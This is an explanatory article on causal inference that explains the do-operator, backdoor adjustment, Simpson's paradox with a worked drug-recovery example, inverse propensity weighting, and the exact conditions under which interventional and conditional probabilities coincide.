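# When the do-operator reduces to ordinary conditioning: backdoor and front-door adjustment and the independence assumptions behind them

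## What is the difference between observing X = x and setting X = x?

The do-operator is notation from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions. P(y|do(x)) is the probability that an outcome Y takes the value y when someone sets a variable X to the value x. The ordinary conditional probability P(y|x) is the probability of y among the cases where X happened to equal x. The two are equal in some systems and differ in others, sometimes by enough to reverse a decision. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation in the 1990s to distinguish them.

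Conditioning on X = x means keeping only the records in which X equals x and looking at Y among them, which leaves the system unchanged. Intervening to set X = x changes the system. Someone fixes X from outside, so its usual causes no longer influence it, and whatever X affects may change. *The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), illustrates the difference with ice cream. Ice cream sales (X) and violent crime (Y) rise together because hot weather (Z, the temperature) raises both, so on a day with high sales, crime was probably high too. But if a city shut all its ice cream shops, the weather and the crime rate would stay the same.

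Suppose that half of all days are hot, that sales are high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool ones, and that violent crime occurs on 60% of hot days and 30% of cool ones, regardless of sales. Of the days with high sales, 80% are hot, so crime occurs on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 54% of them. Crime occurs on 36% of days with low sales. Now suppose the city forces sales to be high every day, perhaps by handing out free cones. Half the days are still hot, so crime occurs on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45% of days. Forcing sales to be low also gives 45%, so changing sales has no effect on crime, even though observing them helps predict it.

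### Structural causal models

To make "changing the system" exact, one needs a description of the system that goes beyond a table of probabilities. The standard one is the structural causal model. In the definition that Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, take over from Pearl, it consists of background variables whose causes lie outside the model, the variables under study, one function for each variable under study, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and some background factors. For the ice cream example the functions are

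z = f_Z(u_Z)
x = f_X(z, u_X)
y = f_Y(z, u_Y)

where u_X covers everything besides temperature that affects sales (prices, holidays), and u_Z and u_Y play the same part for temperature and crime. All the randomness comes from these background terms. The equations run in one direction only, like assignments in a computer program: temperature determines sales, and solving the second line for z would not turn sales into a cause of temperature.

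The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function f_X with the constant x and leaves every other function and the distribution of the background variables unchanged. P(y|do(x)) is defined as the distribution of Y in this altered model. The definition only makes sense if the functions are autonomous, meaning that replacing one does not change the others. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell point out a related assumption, that the intervention has no side effects. For example, forcing a drug on a patient with religious objections to it may affect recovery by a route other than the drug, and the model then has to include that route explicitly.

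Park and Lee give an example of a clinic in which observing and setting lead to opposite choices. A patient's age, rescaled to a number U spread evenly between 0 and 1, affects both treatment and recovery. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth (U ≥ 0.8) and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if U < 0.4, and under treatment 1 if U < 0.4 − η, where 0 < η < 0.4, so treatment 1 is worse. If η = 0.1, nobody who received treatment 0 recovers, because they all have U ≥ 0.8, while 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of those who received treatment 1 recover. Someone choosing by these observed rates would pick treatment 1, but setting the treatment for the whole population gives 40% recovery under treatment 0 and 30% under treatment 1.

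### Causal graphs and the factor that an intervention removes

People rarely know the functions. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell point out in *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016) that most causal knowledge is qualitative. We are sure that sex affects height and that height affects performance at basketball, but we would hesitate to put numbers on either effect. A causal graph records this qualitative knowledge. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and it has no cycles, so no variable causes itself. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows forward. The ice cream graph is X ← Z → Y.

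If the graph has no cycles and the background terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ)

For ice cream this gives P(x, y, z) = P(z) P(x|z) P(y|z). The factor P(x|z) describes how sales respond to temperature, and this is the mechanism that an intervention on sales disables. So the distribution under do(x) keeps every factor except that one:

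P(y, z | do(x)) = P(z) P(y|z)

Under the general rule, called truncated factorisation, setting X to x removes the factor P(x | parents of X) and substitutes x for X in the remaining factors. Setting several variables at once removes the factor of each. Pearl's (2009) survey *Causal inference in statistics* stresses that the rule needs only the structure of the graph, and no assumption about the form of the functions or the distribution of the background terms.

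A comparison with ordinary conditioning shows where the two operations part. Conditioning divides the joint distribution by P(x), whereas intervening divides it by P(x|z):

P(y, z | x) = P(x, y, z) / P(x)
P(y, z | do(x)) = P(x, y, z) / P(x|z)

The first line uses the distribution of temperature on days with sales x, while the second uses its distribution over all days. With the numbers above, 80% of days are hot under the first distribution and 50% under the second. Summing the second line over z gives the adjustment formula, which the next section derives in general.

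### Which paths carry association

A graph also determines which variables must be independent of each other, and d-separation is the rule for identifying them. A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, regardless of which way they point. Paths are built from three patterns.

- In a chain, X → M → Y, the variable X affects Y only by way of M, so once M is known, X has nothing to add about Y.
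- In a fork, X ← Z → Y, the two ends vary together because they share a cause, and they stop doing so among cases where that cause has the same value.
- In a collider, X → W ← Y, two independent causes meet in a common effect, and learning the effect makes them dependent, because evidence against one cause then counts in favour of the other.

Collider dependence surprises most people. Pearl illustrates it with two fair coins. The tosses are independent, but once a witness reports that at least one coin came up tails, heads on the first means tails on the second.

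A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. If the set blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set in every distribution the graph can generate. If any path stays open, X and Y are usually dependent given the set, though exact cancellations can make them independent.

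A backdoor path is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y in the ice cream graph. Backdoor paths can carry association between X and Y but never an effect of X, because effects of X travel along arrows that leave X. Intervening on X removes all the arrows into X, and so every backdoor path. Conditioning on X = x leaves the graph unchanged, so association along any open backdoor path contributes to P(y|x). When common causes of X and Y make P(y|x) differ from P(y|do(x)) in this way, the difference is called confounding.

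Pearl rejects defining confounding without causal language, as the presence of a third variable associated with both X and Y. A variable M on the path X → M → Y is associated with both but does not confound their relationship, because it is part of how X affects Y.

### Potential outcomes

Potential outcomes notation, which is older than the do-operator and more common in medicine and economics, describes the effect of setting X for each individual. The potential outcome Y_x is the value Y would take for a given person if X were x. Each person has one potential outcome for each value of X, but we can observe at most one of them, because a patient who took the drug cannot also have gone without it. In a structural causal model, Y_x is the solution for Y after we replace the function for X with the constant x, so P(Y_x = y) and P(y|do(x)) are the same quantity.

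Three conditions connect potential outcomes to data. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates them with an invented study of heart transplants in 20 patients. Nine of the 12 patients in critical condition receive a transplant, as do four of the other eight. Seven of the 13 transplant patients die (54%), against three of the seven without a transplant (43%), so transplants look harmful. But with or without a transplant, two thirds of the critical patients die, and a quarter of the others do. If those rates hold for everyone in each group, ten of the 20 would die whether all or none received a transplant.

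Consistency is the condition that Y equals Y_x for everyone whose observed X is x. For example, a patient who had the transplant and survived would also have survived if an experimenter had assigned the transplant. Consistency always holds in a structural causal model, but analysts who start from potential outcomes have to assume it. It can fail if "transplant" covers several procedures with different results, because Y_x then has no single meaning. Hernán and Robins therefore ask for a description of the intervention about as detailed as a trial protocol.

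Ignorability is independence of Y_x from X, either unconditionally or within levels of a set of measured variables Z. Epidemiologists tend to call it exchangeability, and other authors call it unconfoundedness. In the transplant study, unconditional ignorability fails because 69% of the treated patients were in critical condition, against 43% of the untreated. Ignorability holds within levels of condition if no other cause of death differs between the two groups. The assumption concerns Y_x, not Y. In a randomised trial of a drug that works, Y depends on X, but Y_x is still independent of X because the coin flip that assigned the treatment was unrelated to how each patient would respond.

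Positivity requires that P(x|z) be greater than zero for every value x under study and every value z that occurs in the population. If doctors gave a transplant to every critical patient, we could not learn from the data how critical patients fare without one. The condition applies only to the variables needed for ignorability, so we don't have to check that blue-eyed patients received both treatments. Park and Lee's clinic violates positivity at every age, because every patient at or above the age cutoff had treatment 0 and every patient below it had treatment 1. Recording everyone's age would therefore not have made it possible to adjust for age.

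We can sometimes check positivity in the data by looking for empty cells. We can't check ignorability this way, because we would have to compare the outcome under treatment between treated people and similar untreated people, and we don't know that outcome for the untreated. If doctors preferred to give hearts to non-smokers and nobody recorded smoking, the 20 records would look the same.

### The graph is an assumption

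The same difficulty affects graphs. The ice cream graph implies that sales and crime are independent on days of equal temperature, which data could refute. But data could not distinguish it from the chain X → Z → Y, in which ice cream sales heat the air and the heat leads to crime, because the chain implies the same independence and fits the invented figures equally well. Truncated factorisation on the chain removes only P(x) and gives P(y|do(x)) = P(y|x), so forcing sales to be high would put crime at 54% of days instead of 45%. We reject the chain because we know from outside the data that ice cream sales do not heat the air.

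Less absurd cases are harder to judge. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell mention a University of Winnipeg study that found a correlation between heavy texting and "shallowness" in teenagers, which news outlets took to mean that texting makes teenagers shallow. Shallow teenagers may like texting more, or some third factor may produce both. Pearl's general principle is that every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. A statistical prior tends to matter less as the sample grows, but the answer stays as sensitive to a causal assumption with a million records as with a hundred.

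Most of a graph's assumptions are in the arrows it leaves out. Drawing an arrow from X to Y allows for an effect of any size, while leaving it out assumes that X has no direct effect on Y. Authors usually draw a hidden common cause as a dashed or two-headed arrow between the variables it affects, and leaving that arrow out assumes there is no such cause.

### Why the distinction matters in machine learning

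A model fitted to minimise prediction error on logged data approximates P(y|x), or a summary of it such as the mean. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) therefore place supervised and unsupervised learning on the lowest of three levels, seeing. The effects of actions belong to the second level, doing, and questions about what would have happened had things gone differently belong to the third, imagining. Good accuracy on held-out records is evidence only about the first level, seeing.

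*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) repeats a classic example. European regions with more storks tend to have higher birth rates, so a model with stork counts as its input will predict births well. If a government used the same model to predict the effect of doubling the number of storks, the model would wrongly predict more births. In the paper's medical example, doctors reserve an intensive treatment for high-risk patients, and a model fitted to their records can associate the treatment with bad outcomes even where it helps. A hospital can still use this model to forecast how its current patients will fare under current practice, but to choose treatments it needs P(y|do(x)).

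However, Madapathi notes in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) that P(y|x) and P(y|do(x)) are the same for a software agent that takes account of its own action and the complete state of its environment, as long as no hidden factor influences both what the agent does and what happens next. A generic predictor can then learn the effects of actions from logs alone, provided they cover the relevant states and actions. He tested this in simulated systems with known mechanisms, where the training logs contained randomly chosen interventions on one variable at a time. He scored unsafe choices on a scale where 0 is a planner with access to the true system and 1 is a planner that ignores the effects of its actions. On systems of ten variables, a model with a separate mechanism for each variable scored 0.25 and the best generic predictor scored 0.31, a gap within the noise. On actions that set two variables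 at once, which never occurred in training, the gap widened to 0.18 against 0.28. These are small synthetic systems, but the pattern is to be expected, since the equality of the two distributions does not guarantee accurate predictions for actions missing from the logs.

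## How does the backdoor formula replace an intervention with conditional probabilities?

We observed the system without the intervention, so we can't read P(y|do(x)) off a table of observations. The backdoor formula expresses it in terms of probabilities that we can compute from the table.

The usual illustration has a drug X, recovery Y and gender Z. Gender affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, and the drug affects recovery, so the arrows are Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Write P for the distribution of the recorded data and Pₘ for the distribution after someone sets X from outside, which removes the arrow from Z to X. The derivation in *The Effects of Interventions* then takes four lines:

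(1) P(y|do(x)) = Pₘ(y|x)
(2) = Σ_z Pₘ(y|x,z) Pₘ(z|x)
(3) = Σ_z Pₘ(y|x,z) Pₘ(z)
(4) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)

Line 1 is the definition of the do-operator, and line 2 is the law of total probability, which holds in any distribution. Line 3 replaces Pₘ(z|x) with Pₘ(z), which requires Z to be independent of X in the altered system.

Line 4 replaces the probabilities of the altered system with those of the recorded one. This requires the distribution of Z, and the distribution of Y given X and Z, to be the same in both systems. Giving everybody the drug does not change the proportions of men and women, so Pₘ(z) = P(z). If a woman who takes the drug recovers with the same probability whether she chose it or a doctor assigned it, then Pₘ(y|x,z) = P(y|x,z).

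The independence of gender and drug use in line 3 holds under the intervention, because once someone else decides who takes the drug, gender no longer influences drug use. In the observed data the two are dependent, which is the reason to adjust for gender. An association between Z and X in the records is therefore consistent with the formula. The data must still satisfy positivity, since P(y|x,z) is undefined where nobody with Z = z had X = x.

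Line 2 is also true of the recorded distribution, so we can set the observational and interventional quantities next to each other:

P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z|x)
P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)

Ordinary conditioning and the backdoor formula average the same outcome rates, P(y|x,z), but conditioning weights them by P(z|x) and the backdoor formula weights them by P(z), where z was temperature in the ice cream example. This difference in weights accounts for the entire gap between the two results, which the next section expresses as a covariance.

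In a randomised trial, randomisation removes the arrow from Z to X, so the recorded data already come from Pₘ. P(z|x) equals P(z) for every Z that precedes treatment, measured or not, and P(y|x) is the causal effect without any adjustment. Trial analysts often adjust anyway to reduce sampling noise.

### The drug example

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work the formula on invented records of 700 patients who could choose whether to take a drug.

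| | Drug: recovered | No drug: recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Women | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Among both men and women, those who took the drug did better than those who did not, but in the combined data the drug takers did worse. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox or Simpson's reversal, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

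The weights explain it. Of the 350 drug takers, 75% were women, who recover less often with or without the drug. Of the 350 who went without, 77% were men. Conditioning on drug use therefore compares a mostly female group with a mostly male one. The backdoor formula gives both groups the population's mix, which is 357 men (51%) and 343 women (49%):

P(recovery|do(drug)) = 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 = 0.832
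P(recovery|do(no drug)) = 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 = 0.782

| | Conditioning | Backdoor formula |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.780 | 0.832 |
| No drug | 0.826 | 0.782 |
| Difference | −0.046 | +0.050 |

The textbook rounds the recovery rates before averaging them. The raw counts give 0.833 and 0.779, a difference of 0.054. In both calculations the drug raises recovery by about five percentage points, but someone relying on the conditional probabilities would withhold it.

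In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) argues that the reversal is surprising because people read the numbers causally. Students quickly get used to the fact that ratios of sums can be ordered differently from the ratios that make them up, but no drug could help men, help women and harm people in general. Pearl supports this intuition with what he calls a sure-thing theorem. If an action raises the probability of an outcome in every subpopulation, it also raises that probability in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subpopulations. This follows from the backdoor formula, because if P(y|x,z) rises for every z and the weights P(z) stay fixed, the sum rises too.

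Not every reversal comes from a common cause. In *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, Dong, Cai and Zhao give causal examples of reversals that arise from chance associations (such as genetic drift in a small population), from badly chosen aggregate variables, and from units that affect one another. They concede that chance associations strong enough to produce a reversal are unlikely in large samples. Collecting more data doesn't resolve the other two cases, because the graph describes the system poorly and no choice of adjustment set fixes that.

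### The same numbers with blood pressure

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell then reuse the counts in a different example, where Z is the patient's blood pressure at the end of the study. The drug helps by lowering blood pressure, but it is also toxic. They swap the column labels, so 289 of 350 patients recovered with the drug and 273 of 350 without it. Among patients with low blood pressure, 87% of those who took the drug recovered, compared with 93% of those who didn't. Among those with high blood pressure, the figures were 69% and 73%.

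The graph is X → Z → Y with a direct arrow X → Y. No arrow enters X, so intervening on X removes no arrows and Pₘ is the same as P. The correct adjustment set is empty, so P(y|do(x)) = P(y|x), and the drug raises recovery from 78% to 83%. An analyst who adjusted for blood pressure would get 78% with the drug and 83% without it, and would reject an effective treatment.

This analyst's mistake is in line 3 of the derivation. In the altered system the drug still lowers blood pressure, so Z still depends on X. If everybody took the drug, 77% would have low blood pressure, as 270 of the 350 drug takers did. The formula instead uses 51%, the share with low blood pressure in the two groups combined, so it leaves out most of the drug's benefit but still counts its toxicity.

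We cannot tell from the counts which of the two graphs is correct. Both graphs connect every pair of variables, so neither implies an independence we could test against the data, and each can generate any table that the other can. Choosing between the split and the combined table requires knowing that drugs do not change a patient's gender but can change blood pressure.

### The backdoor criterion

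In the gender example Z was the only parent of X. More generally, adjusting for all the parents of X gives P(y|do(x)) unless Y is one of them, because an intervention on X cuts off exactly the parents' influence on X. (If Y is a parent of X, setting X has no effect on Y, so P(y|do(x)) is P(y).) Some of the parents are usually unmeasured, so we need to know which other variables we can adjust for instead.

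Pearl's backdoor criterion is the standard test. A set Z satisfies it for the effect of X on Y if

- Z contains no descendants of X, and
- Z blocks all the backdoor paths from X to Y.

If Z passes, then P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z).

For example, suppose that socioeconomic status, U, affects whether patients receive a drug and also affects their weight, Z, and that weight affects recovery. The study recorded weight but not status. The backdoor path is X ← U → Z → Y, and weight blocks it, so adjusting for weight is enough even though weight has no influence on who gets the drug. To see why, start from the formula that adjusts for the true parent, U, and bring in Z:

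P(y|do(x)) = Σ_u P(y|x,u) P(u)
= Σ_u Σ_z P(y|x,z,u) P(z|x,u) P(u)
= Σ_u Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z|u) P(u)
= Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)

The third line uses two independences implied by d-separation in the graph: recovery is independent of status given drug use and weight, and weight is independent of drug use given status. Summing over u then leaves P(z), which removes the unmeasured variable from the formula. If the study had measured both status and weight, and the graph were correct, adjusting for either would give the same answer. Different answers in a large enough sample would therefore be evidence against the graph.

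### Why descendants and colliders cause trouble

We want the adjustment set to block the spurious paths, leave the causal paths open and open no new spurious paths. Adjusting for descendants of X can interfere with the last two aims. Adjusting for a mediator, such as blood pressure, blocks part of the effect, and adjusting for a consequence of the mediator does the same to a lesser degree.

A descendant of X can also be a collider. Freni, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions*, give a numerical example in which X affects M, M affects Y, and both X and Y affect W. Each variable is the sum of its direct causes plus independent noise with variance 1. There is no confounding, so the mean of Y given X = 1 and the mean of Y after setting X = 1 are both 1. Adjusting for W gives −1/3. Because W is roughly the sum of X and Y, a higher X goes with a lower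 Y among cases with the same W, so the adjusted effect has the wrong sign. If W were a common cause of X and Y, the same formula would be correct.

A similar problem may explain the birth-weight paradox in epidemiology, which Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) discuss in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*. Infants of smokers die more often than infants of non-smokers, but among infants with low birth weight the reverse is true. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do birth defects and malnutrition. A low-weight infant whose mother did not smoke probably has one of these other problems, which may well be more dangerous. So comparing only low-weight infants can make smoking look protective even if it harms every infant.

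Many textbooks advise adjusting for anything determined before treatment and nothing determined after it, but some variables determined before treatment should be left out, and some determined after it can be included. Suppose we want to know whether one person's civic engagement (X) increases another's (Y), and we only look at pairs of friends. Friendship (W) came before either person's engagement, but it depends on the characters of both people (U₁ and U₂), which also affect their own engagement. The path X ← U₁ → W ← U₂ → Y is closed until we condition on friendship, which we do by looking only at friends. Epidemiologists call the resulting error M-bias, after the shape of the graph.

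If friendship also affected the second person's engagement directly and both characters were unmeasured, no adjustment set would work. Leaving W out would keep the path X ← U₁ → W → Y open, and adjusting for it would open the path through U₂. Cinelli and colleagues show that we can't say which error is larger without further assumptions. If we had measured either character, we could adjust for it together with W and get the right answer. So a collider can belong in an adjustment set, as long as something else in the set blocks the path it opens.

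Variables that Y affects are also bad controls. Adjusting for one generally distorts the estimate, but if X has no effect on Y, the adjusted association is still zero. An analyst can therefore adjust for such a variable to test whether X affects Y, but not to measure the effect.

### The complete adjustment criterion

The backdoor criterion is sufficient, but some sets that fail it still give the right answer. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, give a criterion that picks out every set that works. Call a path causal if all its arrows point from X towards Y. For a single treatment X, a set Z is valid if and only if

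- Z contains no variable that comes after X on a causal path from X to Y, and no descendant of such a variable, and
- Z blocks every non-causal path between X and Y.

The ban on descendants of X now covers only those that lie on a causal path from X to Y, and their descendants. The blocking requirement also covers non-causal paths that start with an arrow out of X, such as X → W ← Y, which the backdoor criterion handled by banning W.

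"If and only if" here refers to all the models that share a graph. If Z meets both conditions, the formula is correct in every one of them. If Z fails either condition, the formula is wrong in at least one of them, though it may be right in others by coincidence. For example, suppose we adjust for M in the chain X → M → Y. Since P(y|x,m) = P(y|m), the formula gives Σ_m P(y|m) P(m) = P(y) for every x, which implies that X has no effect on Y even when the effect is large.

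Shpitser and colleagues give an example of a valid adjustment set that the backdoor criterion rejects. A researcher studies a drug with an immediate outcome and knows which patients abuse alcohol, but not whether the drinking began before or after they took the drug. If the drinking came first, it may affect both drug use and the outcome, so the researcher has to adjust for it. If it came afterwards, it had no time to affect the outcome, so the graph is Z ← X → Y, where X is the drug, Y the outcome and Z the drinking. The backdoor criterion rejects Z in this graph because Z is a descendant of X. But Y is independent of Z given X, so P(y|x,z) = P(y|x), and averaging over P(z) gives P(y|x), which equals P(y|do(x)) here. The researcher can therefore adjust for drinking without knowing which came first.

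With one treatment variable X, the wider criterion identifies no effects that the backdoor criterion misses, because removing the descendants of X from any valid set leaves a set that satisfies the backdoor criterion. *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (Perković, Textor and colleagues, 2016) shows that when we set several variables at once, there can be a valid adjustment set but no backdoor set. The paper also gives proofs for a revised version of the criterion that Shpitser had left unpublished, and extends it to graphs in which the direction of some arrows is unknown.

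Checking the blocking condition path by path soon becomes impractical. If X, Y and ten other variables are all connected to one another, there are almost ten million paths between X and Y. Perković and colleagues avoid listing them by deleting the first arrow of every causal path from X to Y and then checking whether Z d-separates X from Y in the remaining graph. A computer can do this check quickly even for large graphs.

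In potential-outcome terms, the derivation has fewer steps:

P(Y_x = y) = Σ_z P(Y_x = y|z) P(z)
= Σ_z P(Y_x = y|x,z) P(z)
= Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)

The second line uses ignorability within levels of Z, and the third uses consistency. Shpitser and colleagues prove that the formula is correct in every model with a given graph exactly when ignorability holds in every model with that graph, meaning that Y_x is independent of X given Z. A researcher who adjusts for Z without drawing a graph is therefore relying on ignorability, whether or not they state it, because any other assumption strong enough to justify the adjustment would imply it.

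This condition does not require Z to contain every cause of Y, be independent of X, or include every common cause of X and Y, as the weight example showed.

### Weighting by inverse propensity

If we multiply and divide each term of the backdoor formula by the propensity P(x|z), the numerator becomes the joint distribution of the data:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(x|z) P(z) / P(x|z) = Σ_z P(x,y,z) / P(x|z)

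The backdoor formula weights each record with X = x by 1/P(x|z). Ordinary conditioning gives all of these records the same weight, 1/P(x), which is 700/350 = 2 in the drug example.

In that example, 87 of the 357 men took the drug, a propensity of 0.244, so each male drug taker gets a weight of 1/0.244, or 4.10. Of the 343 women, 263 took it, a propensity of 0.767, so each female drug taker gets a weight of 1.30. With these weights, the drug takers count as 357 men and 343 women. The 81 men who recovered count as 332.4 and the 192 women who recovered count as 250.4, for a total of 582.8 out of 700. The recovery rate is therefore 0.833, the same as the earlier result from the raw counts. Repeating this for the patients who did not take the drug gives 0.779. After reweighting, drug takers and non-takers are both 51% male, so gender and drug use are independent, as they would be in the altered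 system.

The weighted form gives nothing new when Z is a single variable with two values, but it is useful when Z contains dozens of variables. Most combinations of their values then have few records or none, so we can't estimate P(y|x,z) separately for each. Instead, we can fit a model of the propensity and sum over the records we have. Z must still satisfy the backdoor criterion. *The Effects of Interventions* warns that weighting by a set that fails the criterion can produce more bias than not adjusting at all.

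A few records with small propensities can dominate the estimate, because a record with a propensity of 0.01 counts 100 times. The choice among valid adjustment sets therefore matters. Cinelli and colleagues explain that adjusting for causes of Y tends to make the estimate more precise, while adjusting for a variable that affects only X tends to make it less precise and removes no bias. If an unmeasured common cause of X and Y remains, adjusting for a variable that affects only X amplifies the existing bias in linear models.

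Statistical work on adjustment often defines a valid set in a way that limits the weights. For a binary treatment, *Optimal Covariate Adjustment beyond the Average Treatment Effect* (2026) requires ignorability given Z and a constant c > 0 such that every propensity lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.01, no record gets a weight above 100. Adding variables to Z makes the bound on propensities harder to satisfy, because the better Z predicts X, the closer the propensities come to 0 and 1.

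## When exactly does P(y|do(x)) equal P(y|x)?

Conditioning and the backdoor formula both average the outcome rates P(y|x,z) over z, but conditioning weights them by P(z|x) and the backdoor formula by P(z). They agree when both sets of weights give the same average.

### The gap as a covariance

Let Z be a valid adjustment set with P(x|z) > 0 for every z. Bayes' rule gives P(z|x) = P(x|z) P(z) / P(x), so if E stands for an average over P(z), then

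P(y|x) = E[P(y|x,Z) P(x|Z)] / P(x)
P(y|do(x)) = E[P(y|x,Z)]

The average of the propensity P(x|Z) is P(x), so multiplying the second line by E[P(x|Z)] / P(x) changes nothing. Subtracting it from the first line leaves the mean of a product minus the product of the means, which is a covariance:

P(y|x) − P(y|do(x)) = Cov(P(y|x,Z), P(x|Z)) / P(x)

P(y|x) is higher than P(y|do(x)) if the groups that tend to have X = x are also the groups in which y is more common when X = x.

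In the drug example Z is gender. Men took the drug at a rate of 0.244 and recovered on it at a rate of 0.931, while the rates for women were 0.767 and 0.730. When Z has two values, the covariance is the product of their shares, the difference in recovery rates and the difference in rates of taking the drug, here 0.51 × 0.49 × (0.931 − 0.730) × (0.244 − 0.767) = −0.0263. Dividing by P(x) = 0.5 gives −0.0525, which is the observed recovery rate of 0.780 minus the adjusted rate of 0.8325. The same calculation gives +0.047 for patients who did not take the drug, and together these two errors produce Simpson's reversal.

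A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the gap is small if either the propensity or the outcome rate barely changes with z. If 49% of men and 51% of women had taken the drug, the gap for drug takers would have been −0.002.

### Conditions that make the gap zero

A covariance is zero if either of its arguments is constant. This gives two sufficient conditions for a valid set Z:

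- Z is independent of X, so P(x|z) = P(x) for every z.
- Y is independent of Z given X, so P(y|x,z) = P(y|x) for every z.

Randomising X satisfies the first condition. The second holds if Z, which might be the distance to the nearest clinic, affects who gets the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome.

Greenland and Pearl (2010), in *Adjustments and their Consequences*, prove that adjusting for Z returns P(y|x) under either condition, and trace the result to Udny Yule. Their proof works for any variable Z, causal or not, because it compares two quantities we can compute from the records. To conclude anything about P(y|do(x)), we also need Z to be valid for adjustment. A patient's birthday is presumably independent of whether they took the drug, but this tells us nothing about the drug's effect, because adjusting for birthdays does not remove the confounding by gender.

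When Z consists of several variables, they have to be independent of X jointly. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are fair coins, Y is 1 when they differ, and X equals Y 90% of the time without affecting it. Each coin on its own is independent of X, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the confounding. But P(Y=1|X=1) is 0.9, while P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.5.

There is also a mixed case, in which Z as a whole satisfies neither condition. Suppose Z splits into Z₁ and Z₂ such that

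- Z₁ is independent of X, and
- Y is independent of Z₂ given X and Z₁.

For example, Z₁ might be a gene that affects recovery but not who takes the drug, and Z₂ the distance to the clinic, which affects who takes the drug but not recovery. Z is associated with X through distance and with Y through the gene, but neither factor affects both. The outcome rate in the covariance then depends only on Z₁, and averaging the propensity over Z₂ for a given z₁ gives P(x|z₁), which equals P(x), so the covariance is zero.

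The mixed case is an instance of a theorem by James Robins. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) illustrates the theorem with breast implants and breast cancer. Suppose it is enough to adjust for diet, exercise, drinking and smoking. We can leave out drinking and smoking if drinking is independent of having implants given diet and exercise, and smoking is independent of cancer given implants, diet, exercise and drinking. When no variables remain to adjust for, the theorem gives the mixed case.

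We can also discard variables in the other order. In the civic engagement example of the previous section, if friendship has no direct effect on the second person's engagement, then friendship and the first person's character together form a sufficient set. We can drop friendship because it is independent of the first person's engagement given that person's character. We can then drop character because it is independent of the second person's engagement given the first's, so P(y|x) equals P(y|do(x)). The review *Confounder Selection* (2022) describes statistical tests as an alternative to selecting variables by what we know about the causes of treatment and outcome. We can use such tests to remove variables from a set we already know to be sufficient, but not to show that the set is sufficient.

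The conditions refer to probabilities, so they can fail to hold exactly in a particular group of patients. In a randomised trial, for example, the treated group may happen to be older than the control group. Greenland and colleagues call such a trial confounded, even if everyone followed the protocol, and say that randomisation makes confounding zero on average and small in large samples.

### The same conditions in potential outcomes

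Each of these conditions implies that the potential outcome Y_x is independent of X. To show this, take "valid" to mean that ignorability holds within levels of Z. Ignorability and consistency then give the distribution of Y_x among people whose observed treatment was some value x′, whether or not x′ is x:

P(Y_x = y | X = x′) = Σ_z P(Y_x = y | x′, z) P(z|x′) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z|x′)

Only the weights P(z|x′) involve x′. If Z is independent of X, they equal P(z) and x′ drops out. If Y is independent of Z given X, every rate P(y|x,z) equals P(y|x), and since the weights sum to 1, the sum is also P(y|x). In the mixed case, the rates depend only on z₁, so the sum becomes Σ P(y|x,z₁) P(z₁|x′), and P(z₁|x′) equals P(z₁). In all three cases the sum is the same for every x′, so Y_x is independent of X.

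In the drug example, the same formula gives different recovery rates for takers and non-takers. The takers' rate was 0.780. The non-takers, who were mostly men, would have recovered on the drug at a rate of 0.931 × 0.771 + 0.730 × 0.229 = 0.885. Half the patients were takers, so the average is 0.8325, which is the backdoor result.

Potential outcomes also give a necessary and sufficient condition that does not involve Z. By consistency, P(y|x) is P(Y_x = y | X = x), and by definition, P(y|do(x)) is P(Y_x = y). The two are equal for every y if and only if Y_x is independent of the event X = x, meaning that outcomes under x would have the same distribution among people who had x as in the whole population.

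If X has only two values, being independent of the event X = x is the same as being independent of X. If X has more values, independence of the event is the weaker condition. Suppose a third of patients choose no drug, a third a low dose and a third a high dose, and that without the drug 40%, 20% and 60% of these groups would recover. The recovery rate without the drug is then 40% both among those who chose no drug and in the whole population, so P(y|do(x)) = P(y|x) when x is "no drug". But patients' chance of recovering without the drug still depends on which dose they chose.

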